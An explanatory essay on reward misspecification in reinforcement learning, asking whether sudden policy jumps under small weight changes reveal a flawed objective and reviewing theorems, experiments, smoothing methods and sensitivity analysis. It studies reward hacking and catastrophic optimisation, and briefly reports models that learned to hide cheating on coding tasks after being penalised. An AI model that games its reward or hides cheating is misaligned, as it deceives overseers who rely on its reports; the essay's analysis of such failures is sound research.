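The theorem applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever agents can rarely return to the most rewarding states and can easily stay in promising but unrewarding ones. They concede that real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value.

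A large error in the reward doesn't always cause bad behaviour, even over many steps. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) studies programs that learn by trial and error which option is best, using a model of the rewards that is wrong by up to ρ. For a standard algorithm, the worst-case loss over T steps is ρT. But the paper also gives examples where the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, even though the error is larger than the gap between the best and second-best options. A wrong reward causes a lasting loss only if it makes the program keep choosing the wrong option.

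### Capable agents and incomplete objectives

An agent that can bring about more outcomes has more ways to score well on what the objective includes by sacrificing what the objective omits. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) makes a similar point and adds that this can happen without the agent deceiving anyone.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to show how much a designer would have to specify to make a very capable agent safe. They start from two baselines. One is the best expected result of a policy that uses no information about the world or people's preferences. An untrained robot, for example, would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The other is the result of a highly capable agent maximising an objective unrelated to what people value. Marklund and colleagues argue that this would usually be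 much worse, because the agent might rearrange the world in ways people would hate. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between the two baselines.

Their main theorem says that to stay above the threshold, the stated objective must contain at least

D/a

bits of information about people's true preferences. Here a is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it aimed for. D measures how far the threshold is above the result of optimising an unrelated objective. The reason for dividing by a is that the agent may find that the first safe outcome on a list is impossible, and the second too, so the objective has to identify enough safe outcomes to cover these cases.

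How worrying this is depends on how much information the theorem requires. If the threshold is 0.5, the unrelated objective's result counts as 0.001, and a is one in a million, the theorem requires about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

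The theorem also makes strong assumptions. It treats the true rewards of different outcomes as independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about a similar one. A second version allows groups of outcomes with identical rewards, but rewards are still independent across groups. Both versions assume that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment, that the agent finds the exact maximum, and that an outcome's true reward is unrelated to whether the agent can achieve it. Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers could do better by updating the objective as the agent acts, or by limiting how hard the agent optimises. They prove that suitably limited optimisation can do better than the harmless baseline even when the objective contains very little information.

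The theorem has little bearing on jumps. It does not vary a weight or compare nearby objectives, and its proof does not depend on near-ties. A catastrophic policy might beat every alternative by a wide margin under the stated objective, and then no small change in the weights would alter the agent's choice.

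## What experiments show about jumps and misspecified rewards

Theorems and small examples show that both correct and misspecified rewards can produce jumps, but not how often each kind does. Estimating the likelihood ratio requires counting jumps under both. Experiments so far provide a rough count for misspecified rewards and only scattered cases for correct ones.

### Nine deliberately wrong rewards

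In 2022, Pan and colleagues built nine wrong rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions during an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each wrong reward, then scored the resulting policies on the corresponding true reward. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

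In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, behaviour also changed abruptly at some size.

| Type of error | Wrong rewards | True reward fell | Abrupt transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting (right aims, wrong importance) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong operationalisation (a different measure stands in for the aim) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope (right measure, but only part of the system) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
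| Total | 9 | 5 | 4 |

One of the transitions occurred in the traffic case described earlier, where the program was rewarded for high average speed but the true aim was short commutes. The program controlled the acceleration of a few cars and observed the cars just ahead of and behind each one. Highway cars greatly outnumbered merging ones, so when the larger networks stopped their cars on the on-ramp, the average speed rose even though the average commute got longer.

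At the transitions Pan and colleagues reported, the stated reward rose rapidly while the true reward dropped. Training the larger networks had apparently produced a policy with a clearly higher stated reward than training the smaller ones had. When a change in a weight causes the jump, the best stated score barely changes.

Another of their traffic experiments looks more like a case where two policies nearly tie on the stated reward but one does much worse on the true reward. They kept the network the same size but let the agent control acceleration more finely. The stated reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. Even here, though, they changed the agent's abilities rather than the weights in the reward.

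The misweighted rewards are the most relevant to someone who has seen a jump after adjusting a weight. Only one of the four, which penalised lane changes too little, led to a transition. The other three underweighted acceleration, health costs in the epidemic and smooth movement in *Riverraid*, and none of them lowered the true reward as the networks grew. However, the *Riverraid* reward caused harm when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer, so the count depends partly on how they made the agents more capable.

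The diabetes task shows that a wrong reward can do harm without an abrupt change. The reward counted only the patient's health risk, while the true aim was to keep the expected cost of treatment low. Larger networks reduced the risk further but gave more insulin. With insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, their treatment cost more overall.

Four of the nine cases showed a transition, a rate of 44%, but nine cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even for a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 14% to 79%, and these cases were not a random sample of the mistakes designers make. Pan and colleagues invented them to study how rewards go wrong.

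The bigger problem is that the count has no comparison group of correct rewards. Adding one would not be enough, because Pan and colleagues count a transition only when the true reward drops sharply. Larger networks trained on the true reward should usually earn more of it, so they would rarely show such a drop, however abruptly their behaviour changed with size. A fair comparison would count abrupt changes in behaviour under both correct and misspecified rewards, whether or not the true reward fell.

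### Whether unusual behaviour gives a bad policy away

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a large difference in behaviour could identify a harmful policy when nobody can observe the true reward. This is closer to inferring a misspecified objective from a jump.

For five of the misspecified rewards, the researchers chose a trusted policy from a small or medium-sized network and measured how differently other policies acted in the same situations. One researcher had labelled each policy acceptable or problematic according to its true reward. Leaving out the ambiguous ones gave 74 policies, of which 38 were problematic.

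Each percentage below is the chance that a method rates a random problematic policy as more unusual than a random acceptable one, so guessing would give 50%. One method averages the difference in behaviour over time, and the other uses the gap between the largest and smallest differences.

| Task and error | Policies | Problematic | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
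| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 | 7 | 81% | 76% |
| Merging traffic, only part of the road monitored | 16 | 9 | 75% | 57% |
| Merging traffic, speed in place of commute time | 23 | 7 | 55% | 71% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 | 9 | 89% | 74% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 13 | 6 | 60% | 88% |

Unusual behaviour was a good sign of harm in some tasks and almost useless in others. Where the larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, the average difference did little better than guessing. Neither method worked well everywhere, and an engineer without the true reward would not know which one to trust.

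These figures compare harmful policies with harmless ones, but all the policies were trained on wrong rewards, so the test can't show how often a sound reward would produce equally unusual behaviour.

### Small changes to a large language model's reward

Xu varied the reward itself. The starting point was a model with 72 billion parameters that handles both text and images. Xu trained it by reinforcement learning on three kinds of prompt, about safety, human values and general tasks. Each kind had its own reward model, a separate program that scores the answers. Xu compared three versions:

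- Model 1 was the baseline.
- Model 2 had the same prompts in the same proportions, but a slightly modified safety reward model.
- Model 3 had the same reward models as Model 1, but its training data left out about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal.

Models 2 and 3 each scored very differently from Model 1 on a range of safety and human-values benchmarks that did not resemble the training data. Xu presents this as strong evidence that a small change in the reward can cause a large change in the policy, as the theorems about tied actions predict.

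The result fits the theory, but also several other explanations. Xu calls the change to the safety reward model slight but doesn't give its size. The theorems measure a change by the largest difference it makes to the reward for any answer. A modified reward model could score nearly all answers as before and a few very differently, which would make the change small on average but large by the theorems' measure.

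Comparing two versions of a reward also can't show whether the policy jumped or changed steeply but gradually, and Xu describes only the full modification. Suppose that modification lowered a safety score by 10 points. If half of it lowered the score by 5 points and a quarter by 2.5, the response would be steep but gradual. If half and a quarter each still lowered the score by about 10, a jump would be much more likely.

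The gap between Models 1 and 2 could also come from random variation in training. Xu acknowledges that training noise makes results differ from run to run, and describes one model for each condition. Two software frameworks gave comparable training curves and final performance, which is some reassurance. But we would need to know how much the results of several Model 1 runs differ to tell whether the gap is unusual.

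The 200 prompts lay on the boundary between unsafe and normal requests, where Xu thinks rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict. Near-ties between answering and refusing are probably common there, so these prompts may have had a disproportionate influence. Removing 200 random prompts instead would have tested this.

Even a clean demonstration of a jump would not settle whether the objective was misspecified, because nobody knows which version of the safety reward model was closer to people's values. Xu says the theory still lacks systematic experimental tests. Xu also interprets other laboratories' results as jumps. In one case, OpenAI models learned to hide their cheating on coding tasks after being penalized for detectable cheating, but Xu concedes that the size of the reward change in that case is unknown.

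### Sharp changes in objectives that are correct by definition

A benchmark's objective can be correct by definition, because the designers decide what counts as success. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a city where a program divides limited resources among competing demands. The program takes the objective's weights as an input, so a user can change them without retraining it.

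Some of the objectives deliberately include sharp thresholds. One example gives no reward for a good until the city produces more than five units, and then one point for each extra unit. Suppose a city has ten workers. Each worker sent to repair roads earns one point. A clinic needs more than five workers to open, and earns one point for each worker beyond the fifth.

| Workers at the clinic | Points for repairs | Points for the clinic | On the Pareto front? |
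|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | No |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | No |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Yes |

Sending between one and five workers to the clinic wastes them. As the weight on the clinic rises, any aggregation rule that picks only Pareto-optimal allocations must jump from no workers to at least six. A weighted sum jumps from none to all ten when the clinic's weight passes two thirds. If the clinic really needs at least six workers to open, this jump is correct, and an engineer who smoothed it out would make the city worse off.

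Jiang and colleagues compared a problem with smooth objectives with three sharp ones that had the same links between resources and demands. They trained each program five times with different random seeds. On the sharp problems, the results varied much more between runs and were further from the true Pareto front. They attribute this to the large distances that can separate neighbouring solutions on the front, which make the solutions hard to predict from smoothly varying weights. The sharp problems also have rewards that an agent rarely encounters, so these distances may not account for all of the difficulty.

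On one sharp problem, the trained program often produced some of a good but too little to earn any reward for it. The learned policy therefore failed to jump where the optimal policy does.

We can't use these problems to estimate how common jumps are among correct objectives, because Jiang and colleagues made the objectives sharp to challenge learning algorithms.

### Training runs where the weights made little difference

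Some recent experiments changed reward weights by a large factor and found only small effects. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *ProSR*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to answer questions about spatial relations in images. It earned a reward for correct answers in the right format, with two penalties for poor reasoning:

- The *blank-image penalty* applied when the model gave the same answer to a blank image and its uncertainty followed a very similar pattern, which suggests that it had ignored the picture.
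- The *late-uncertainty penalty* applied when the model became less certain towards the end of its reasoning.

Li and colleagues normally gave each penalty a weight of 0.1. They also tried 0.05 and 0.2 for one penalty at a time, and in separate runs removed each penalty. Accuracy below is the average over five benchmarks.

| Weight | Accuracy, varying the blank-image penalty | Same answer without the image | Accuracy, varying the late-uncertainty penalty | Late rise in uncertainty |
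|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.4 | 52.3% | 67.1 | 10.8% |
| 0.05 | 68.5 | 35.6% | 68.8 | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 69.3 | 33.8% | 69.3 | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 69.0 | 34.5% | 69.1 | 0.5% |

Varying either weight between 0.05 and 0.2 changed the average accuracy by less than a point. Late rises in uncertainty were about eleven times as common at a weight of 0.05 as at 0.1, but rare at both.

The largest changes came between weights of 0 and 0.05, when a penalty first entered the reward. Adding a new aim mattered more than adjusting the weight of an existing one. We would expect this if the new term separates policies that were tied before. But Li and colleagues did not test any weights between 0 and 0.05, so these results don't show whether the change was sudden.

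The policy can also change even if the average score stays the same, because two models can both score 69 while getting different questions right. Li and colleagues report a single result for each setting, so some of the small differences may be noise.

Zhao, Di and colleagues (2026), in *MiniOpt*, changed a reward more drastically. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to turn written descriptions of planning problems into working programs. They then tried three ways of rewarding the outcome.

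| Correct answer | Wrong answer | Program fails to run | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.5 | −2 | 59.65% |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 59.36% |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 57.40% |

Raising the reward for a wrong answer from −1.5 to 0 and for a failed program from −2 to −1 had almost no effect on the share of problems solved. That share fell most when a wrong answer and a failed program earned the same reward. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model learns better when correct answers, wrong answers and failed programs all earn different rewards.

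This result is mainly about learning. A correct answer gets the highest reward in every row, so a model that could always find it would have the same optimal policy under all three rewards. The reward values affect the optimal policy only where the model has to choose between imperfect attempts, such as a program that will certainly run but may be wrong and a more ambitious one that may crash.

In another comparison, Zhao and colleagues removed the rewards for format and for a complete description of the problem. Average accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, but scores on individual benchmarks changed more. Accuracy fell from 47.4% to 38.9% on one set of complex problems and rose from 27.8% to 33.3% on another benchmark. The second benchmark has only 18 problems, so the rise amounts to one extra correct answer.

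Both studies show that large changes in a reward's numbers don't always cause large changes in average performance. They may overstate how stable rewards usually are, since researchers tend to build on settings that work reliably. Li and colleagues, for example, adopted the weights that gave the best results. The studies could also have missed a jump, because the tested values are far apart and the networks may not have reached the optimal policy.

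### The missing rate for sound objectives

Suppose Pan and colleagues' 4 in 9 were the rate at which wrong rewards produce jumps. The engineer from the earlier example started out 30% confident that the objective was misspecified. The table shows how much a jump should change that confidence. All the rates for sound rewards are hypothetical.

| Sound rewards that jump | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after seeing a jump |
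|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.9 | 79% |
| 10% | 4.4 | 66% |
| 20% | 2.2 | 49% |
| 40% | 1.1 | 32% |
| 60% | 0.7 | 24% |

If 60% of sound rewards produced jumps, a jump would be slight evidence that the objective is sound. The rate for wrong rewards is also uncertain, with a confidence interval of 14% to 79%. If 20% of sound rewards produce jumps, the ratio of the wrong-reward rate to the sound-reward rate could be anywhere from 0.7 to 3.9.

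An experiment could measure both rates directly. A researcher would choose a varied set of tasks and fix a true reward for each before looking at any policies. The researcher would then write one or more wrong rewards for each task by changing the weights, omitting an aim or substituting a poor measure. Comparing the wrong rewards with the true reward for the same task would keep differences between tasks from distorting the result.

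The researcher would then change each weight by a small amount, say 1%, and repeat the test with 0.5% and 0.25%. A change in outcomes would count as a jump if it exceeded a limit set in advance and did not shrink as the weight changes got smaller. Whoever judged the policies should not know which rewards were correct. In small tasks, a program can calculate the optimal policy exactly, which rules out training noise. With neural networks, the researcher would have to train several copies on each reward and count only changes larger than the usual variation between copies.

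The delivery service example shows how to score one such pair. The service's best plan jumps once whether or not the objective counts the noise from the night vans, though at different weights. If the researcher searched the whole range of weights, this pair would add one jump to each count, and a sample of only such pairs would give a likelihood ratio of 1. If the researcher tested only weights near the one the service chose, the two counts might differ.

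The experiment would need about 60 independent rewards of each kind to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, if 44% of wrong rewards and 20% of sound ones produced jumps. Comparing separate types of error would take more rewards, since four misweighted rewards provide very little evidence about misweighting in general.

Choosing realistic wrong rewards would be harder. Random errors in the weights may produce jumps at a different rate from the errors engineers make, especially those that survive testing and adjustment. It might be better to collect rewards that engineers used and later corrected, and treat the corrected version as the true one. This sample would still leave out errors that nobody had noticed.

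## What a smooth response does and does not show

If misspecified objectives produce jumps more often than sound ones do, then finding no jump is some evidence that an objective is sound. In the invented example, 60% of misspecified objectives and 6% of sound ones show a jump, so 40% and 94% do not. An engineer who is 30% confident that the objective is misspecified should lower that to 15% after finding no jump. If 50% of sound objectives showed jumps instead of 6%, the engineer should lower it only to 26%.

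This reasoning assumes that a jump would be visible if the objective produced one. Some common training methods smooth the policy's response to any reward, sound or faulty. With those methods, a smooth response provides almost no evidence about the objective.

### How random choice smooths the response

Entropy measures how random a policy is. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the available actions, the entropy is

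−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

It is 0 for a policy that always takes the same action and about 0.69 for an even choice between two. Entropy regularisation adds this number, multiplied by a constant called the temperature, to the reward at each step. The best policy then follows a soft choice rule:

probability of an action ∝ exp(score / temperature)

The score is the expected total reward from taking the action, including later entropy bonuses. An exact optimiser takes the highest-scoring action, however small its lead. Under the soft rule, a lead matters only if it is large compared with the temperature.

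Suppose the delivery service picks plan A (all speed) or plan B (all safety) at random each morning. When the speed weight w is 0.49, A scores 4.9 and B scores 5.1. With a temperature of 0.1, the odds of A against B are exp(−0.2/0.1), or about 0.135 to 1, so the service uses A on 12% of days.

| Weight on speed (w) | Chance of A, exact optimiser | Temperature 0.01 | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 1 |
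|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0% | 0% | 12% | 45% |
| 0.499 | 0% | 12% | 45% | 49.5% |
| 0.501 | 100% | 88% | 55% | 50.5% |
| 0.51 | 100% | 100% | 88% | 55% |

Every column uses the same plans, scores and weights. Only the optimiser differs, so the smoothness on the right can't be due to a better objective.

Xu proves a general limit on how much a policy can change under the soft rule. If the reward changes by at most ε for every state and action, then in each state the probability of any set of actions changes by at most

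ε / (2α(1 − γ))

where α is the temperature and γ is the discount factor. The proof combines two facts. The scores change by at most ε/(1 − γ), as they do without the entropy bonus, and the soft rule turns a limited change in scores into a limited change in probabilities. With γ = 0.9 and a reward change of 0.01, the probabilities can shift by at most 0.5 at a temperature of 0.1, and by at most 0.05 at a temperature of 1.

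The bound applies to each state separately, so small shifts can add up over a sequence of states. If a language model's choice of each word may shift by 0.05, the bound guarantees only that the old and new distributions over 100-word answers overlap by 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

### Staying close to a reference model

Developers of language models usually smooth the policy in a slightly different way. They penalise the model for departing from a reference model, normally the same model before reinforcement learning. The penalty is the temperature times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability / reference probability) over the new model's own choices. The soft rule then becomes

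probability of an action ∝ reference probability × exp(score / temperature)

Suppose the delivery service's old habit was to use plan A on 90% of days. At w = 0.49 and a temperature of 0.1, it now uses A on 55% of days, although B has the higher score. A and B become equally likely at w = 0.489, or at w = 0.39 if the temperature is 1. The steepness and location of the response therefore depend partly on the old habit, which may have nothing to do with what customers want.

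Strictly, both methods change the quantity that the optimiser maximises. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning*, treat entropy and closeness to a reference policy as extra objectives, which designers usually combine with the task reward in a weighted sum. On that view, the temperature is one more weight. But few customers want a random choice of delivery plan for its own sake, so the extra term is usually a way to choose a plan rather than a claim about what customers value.

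It can also hedge against errors in the reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) prove in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* that a policy trained with such a penalty is also the best policy against an imagined opponent who can alter the reward within a limited set. In the two-plan example, with an even reference policy, w = 0.49 and a temperature of 0.1, the opponent's worst move lowers B's score by 0.06 and raises A's by 0.14. Both plans then score 5.04, so the service gains nothing by changing its mixture.

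At that temperature, the set contains no alteration that lowers B's score by more than 0.07. In the earlier example, the objective left out 6 points of harm from B's night-time noise, far more than this hedge covers.

### Wrong rewards that respond smoothly

The true reward does not appear in Xu's bound, so the bound holds for any reward. Multiplying both plans' scores by −1 makes the objective favour whichever plan the customers like less. At a temperature of 1, the chance of A then falls from 55% to 45% as w rises from 0.49 to 0.51, so the response is exactly as smooth as before but in the wrong direction.

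A wrong reward can produce a smooth response even under an exact optimiser. The earlier content recommender, for example, drove diversity and well-being to zero even though its best policy changed gradually with the weights.

The penalty for diverging from the reference model does not reliably prevent harm either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the result depends on how often the reward contains very large errors. If the errors are light-tailed (extreme ones are vanishingly rare), loosening the penalty lets optimal policies become arbitrarily useful. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference model.

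Suppose the reference model gives a certain worthless answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 10,000. A new model that gives this answer 1% of the time gains about 100 points of average reward. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.08, because its other answers are distributed as before. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested were consistent with light-tailed errors, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

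### Changing the values or only the choice rule

Designers can also soften or remove a jump in other ways. The table shows several of them applied to all three delivery plans, including the compromise plan C (4 for each aim), assuming the service can draw a plan at random each day.

| Method | What it changes | Chance of A at w = 0.49 | Chance of A at w = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimiser | Nothing | 0% | 100% |
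| Average over weights within 0.05 of w | Nothing, in effect | 0% | 100% |
| Soft rule at temperature 0.1 | Choice rule | 12% | 88% |
| Random pick from the top half | Choice rule | 33% | 67% |
| Plan for the worst reward that has a correlation of 0.9 with the stated one | Choice rule | 45% | 55% |
| Plan for the worst weight within 0.05 of w | Choice rule | 50% | 50% |
| Square roots of each day's scores | Stated values | 0% (C every day) | 0% (C every day) |

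Only the use of square roots assumes something about what people value, which is that speed and safety have diminishing returns. The other methods do not change the stated values, so their smoother responses cannot show that those values are right.

Averaging over uncertain weights doesn't remove the jump, because it amounts to using the average weights, as in the earlier survey example. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) ran into this problem in *Inverse Reward Design*, where they built a robot that treats its reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as the definition. The robot considers many possible true rewards and favours those under which the designer's reward would have produced good behaviour where the designer tested it. If the test maps contained no lava, every weight on lava fits about equally well, so the robot can't rely on the designer's weight for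 it.

Maximising the average over these possibilities would ignore that uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot plan for the worst weights in a sample. In simulated maps where lava covered 5% of the ground, this robot entered lava less often than one that maximised its reward as written. This held even when the designer had given the robot no way to label lava. However, all the methods did much worse when the reward relied on a classifier that could recognise only the familiar terrains.

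If the delivery service plans for the worst weight, it tosses a coin between A and B, because the toss scores 5 whatever the weight is. It does this while its estimate of w is between 0.45 and 0.55. At each end of that range the policy jumps half the distance, to B or to A, so two smaller jumps replace one large one. If the service had to choose a single plan, the jump at 0.5 would remain.

The result also depends on the reference point that counts as zero. If the service measures every plan by its gain over B, B always scores 0 and A's worst score is negative until the estimate of w passes 0.55, so the service keeps B for longer. If it measures gains over A instead, it switches at 0.45. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this sensitivity and compared several reference points before settling on the robot's average behaviour in training. They also concede that a robot this cautious avoids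 unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as the lava.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider a much larger set of possible errors. They assume only that the true reward has a known correlation, r, with the stated one across the situations a reference policy visits. Then they train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst such reward. This reduces to maximising the stated reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy, and the penalty grows as r falls. In five test environments, their policies had better worst-case rewards than policies trained by an earlier method with a similar penalty.

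Their guarantee is useful if the true reward is in the set and the new policy enters only situations that the reference policy also visits. The new policy's true reward then exceeds the reference policy's by at least a calculable amount. The reference policy uses each delivery plan in the table a third of the time. But if B's noise does 6 points of harm at w = 0.49, the plans' true values have a correlation of −0.52 with their stated scores, not 0.9. The smooth mixture of 45% A and 55% B then has a true value of 1.7, compared with 2.7 for the reference policy.

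The random pick from the top half is a quantiliser. *New paper* (2015), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this proposal by Jessica Taylor. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution of actions, such as what people usually do, ranks them by the objective, and picks at random from the top fraction q. With three equally common plans and q = 0.5, the best plan is used on two thirds of the days and the second best on the rest. Because only the ranking matters, A and B swap shares abruptly at w = 0.5, however close their scores are. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to decisions over many steps and shows that the value achieved varies continuously with the parameters. The policy can still jump, as it does in the delivery example.

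A quantiliser limits hidden harm. It takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, so its expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times the base's. The base plans do an average of 2 points of noise damage a day. The quantiliser at w = 0.49 does 4, which is exactly the limit, and an exact optimiser does 6.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that this protection also requires an objective that does not leave out benefits of unlimited size, since these could offset severe harms in the base distribution's average and so conceal them. Carey also tested quantilisers that learned from human demonstrations in three simulated games with flawed rewards. In all three games, the quantilisers did better by the true reward than programs that maximised the flawed one, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one.

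### Mixtures that nobody wants

A smooth policy can be worse than an abrupt one. Xu warns that the soft rule may have a "blurring" effect, making a model's output less decisive, and that it can give noticeable probability to subtly flawed answers. In the delivery example with all three plans, the soft rule with a temperature of 1 would select C on 15% of days at w = 0.49, even though C scores more than a point below B.

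In a single choice among n options, the soft rule gives up at most α ln n of the stated score, where α is the temperature. For three plans at a temperature of 0.1, that is 0.11. The rule also picks one whole plan at random instead of averaging the plans. If a van can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, choosing a side at random is safe, but averaging the two paths would steer the van into the obstacle. However, customers may want to know in advance which service they will get, in which case even a mixture that loses little of the stated score is a mistake.

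Real limits raise a more serious objection. In the factory example, plan Z breaks the exposure limit and scores 59 after a penalty of 41, while plan Y stays within the limit and scores 60. An exact optimiser never chooses Z, but at a temperature of 1 the soft rule chooses it on 27% of days. Raising the penalty to 51 reduces this to about one day in 60,000.

But small chances add up when there are many bad options. Suppose a language model could give one acceptable answer or a million unacceptable ones, each scoring 10 points less. With entropy regularisation at a temperature of 1, it would give an unacceptable answer 98% of the time. A penalty for diverging from a reference model avoids this problem if the reference model rarely gives unacceptable answers. If the reference model gives them 1% of the time, the trained model would give them about once in two million answers.

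Neither method guarantees that the policy stays within a limit. A designer who needs that guarantee can remove the forbidden options first and apply the soft rule only to the rest. The policy then changes gradually with the weights but still jumps when the limit moves past an option, as it should if the limit is real.

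## Testing whether a jump is an artefact or a real threshold

The reservoir engineer's best policy changed when the flood penalty rose from 1,000 points to 1,001. The engineer could smooth the change away without learning what caused it. To find the cause, the engineer has to find the exact penalty at which the policy switches and then check several explanations. Suppose one point stands for $100,000 and the engineer is choosing between three lake levels for the spring.

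| Plan | Power and irrigation (points a year) | Chance of a flood each year | Score at a penalty of 1,000 | Score at a penalty of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lake | 100.02 | 5% | 50.02 | 49.97 |
| Middle lake | 67 | 2% | 47 | 46.98 |
| Low lake | 60 | 1% | 50 | 49.99 |

A plan's score is its benefits minus the penalty times the chance of a flood. The high lake has 40.02 more points in benefits than the low lake, about 26 from power and 14 from irrigation, but it raises the chance of a flood by 4 percentage points, so the two plans tie at a penalty of 1,000.5.

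### Finding every switch

Engineers often look for switches by changing one weight in steps while holding the others fixed. This can miss a plan that is best only between two tested values. If the delivery service's compromise plan C scored 5.1 on both speed and safety, it would be best when the weight on speed was between 0.49 and 0.51. A sweep that went from 0.45 to 0.55 in one step would show one large jump from B to A instead of two smaller ones.

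Changing one weight at a time also misses the effect of combined changes. At a flood penalty of 900, the high lake leads the low lake by about 4 points (26 for power plus 14 for irrigation, minus 36 for floods). It stays ahead if the engineer raises the flood penalty by 8% or lowers the value of either power or irrigation by 8%. But if the engineer makes all three changes together, the low lake leads by about 2 points.

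Multi-criteria decision analysis, which helps people choose between options scored on several criteria, offers more systematic checks. One is the stability interval, the range over which one weight can vary without changing the result if the other weights stay fixed. For the high lake, the stability interval of the flood penalty is 0 to 1,000.5.

Triantaphyllou and Sánchez (1997), in *A Sensitivity Analysis Approach for Some Deterministic Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methods*, varied the options' scores as well as the weights, since both are often imprecise. BPMSG's *Sensitivity Analysis in AHP*, a practitioner's guide, applies their method to a choice of house. House C's score for financing would have to rise from 27.9% to 48.3% before House C swapped ranks with House B, so a small error in that score would not reverse their order.

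The reservoir has no such margin. At a penalty of 1,000 points, the low lake becomes the best plan if the high lake's chance of a flood is 5.003% instead of 5%, and no hydrologist can estimate it that precisely. If the true chance could be anywhere from 4% to 6%, the penalty at which the best plan changes could be anywhere from about 800 to 1,334 points. The engineer could therefore know exactly how much people dislike floods and still not know which plan is better.

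Other methods change all the weights together. *Novel types of sensitivity analysis for additive multiple criteria decision making methods* (1995) presents a way to find the smallest change in the weights that would put a chosen option first. No flood penalty puts the middle lake first, because it beats the low lake only below 700 points and the high lake only above about 1,101. Butler and colleagues (1997), in *Simulation Techniques for the Sensitivity Analysis of Multicriteria Decision-Models*, used simulation to vary all the weights at once and analysed the results statistically. An engineer could estimate this way how often each plan wins, but the estimate would depend on how likely each set of weights is assumed to be.

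With two aims and a weighted sum, a program can find every switch exactly. In an example from Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2010), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Controlled Trial Analysis*, four treatments score (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.6), (0.2, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.4) on two aims. Suppose one treatment is better on the first aim and another is better on the second. They tie when the weight on the second aim is

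lead on the first aim / (lead on the first aim + lead on the second aim)

The first two treatments therefore tie at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), or about 0.43, and the second and third tie at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75. The fourth is never best, because the second beats it on both aims.

When treatment has several stages, switches at later stages also affect earlier choices. With four treatments and ten possible patient conditions, the last stage can have up to 30 switches, three for each condition. Each switch can change how quickly an earlier treatment's score rises or falls with the weight. Lizotte and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the last stage, keeping track of every weight at which a switch occurs.

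In multi-objective reinforcement learning, a convex coverage set is a set of policies that contains at least one optimal policy for every weighted sum of the objectives. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2019) mentions a way to approximate this set by training at "corner weights", where the best policies found so far tie. In the delivery example, a program would find B at w = 0 and A at w = 1, then search for a better plan at w = 0.5, where A and B tie with a score of 5. If C offered 6 for each aim, the search would find it and then check the new ties at 0.4 and 0.6. If C offered only 4, the search would find nothing better and the set would be complete.

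Some switches in a coverage set are small. Abels and colleagues built a game in which a cart collects two kinds of ore and uses fuel. The possible weights divide into seven regions, each with its own optimal policy. Crossing some borders changes which ore the cart seeks or whether it mines at all, while crossing others only makes it accelerate less.

### Treatment choices that depend on the patient

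Doctors and patients often choose between treatments with different strengths, such as a drug that relieves symptoms well and one with milder side effects. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012), in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, argue that trial data alone cannot determine the right trade-off, because that depends on who is deciding. They developed their method for trials in which researchers randomly assign each patient a treatment at each of several stages and record its effects.

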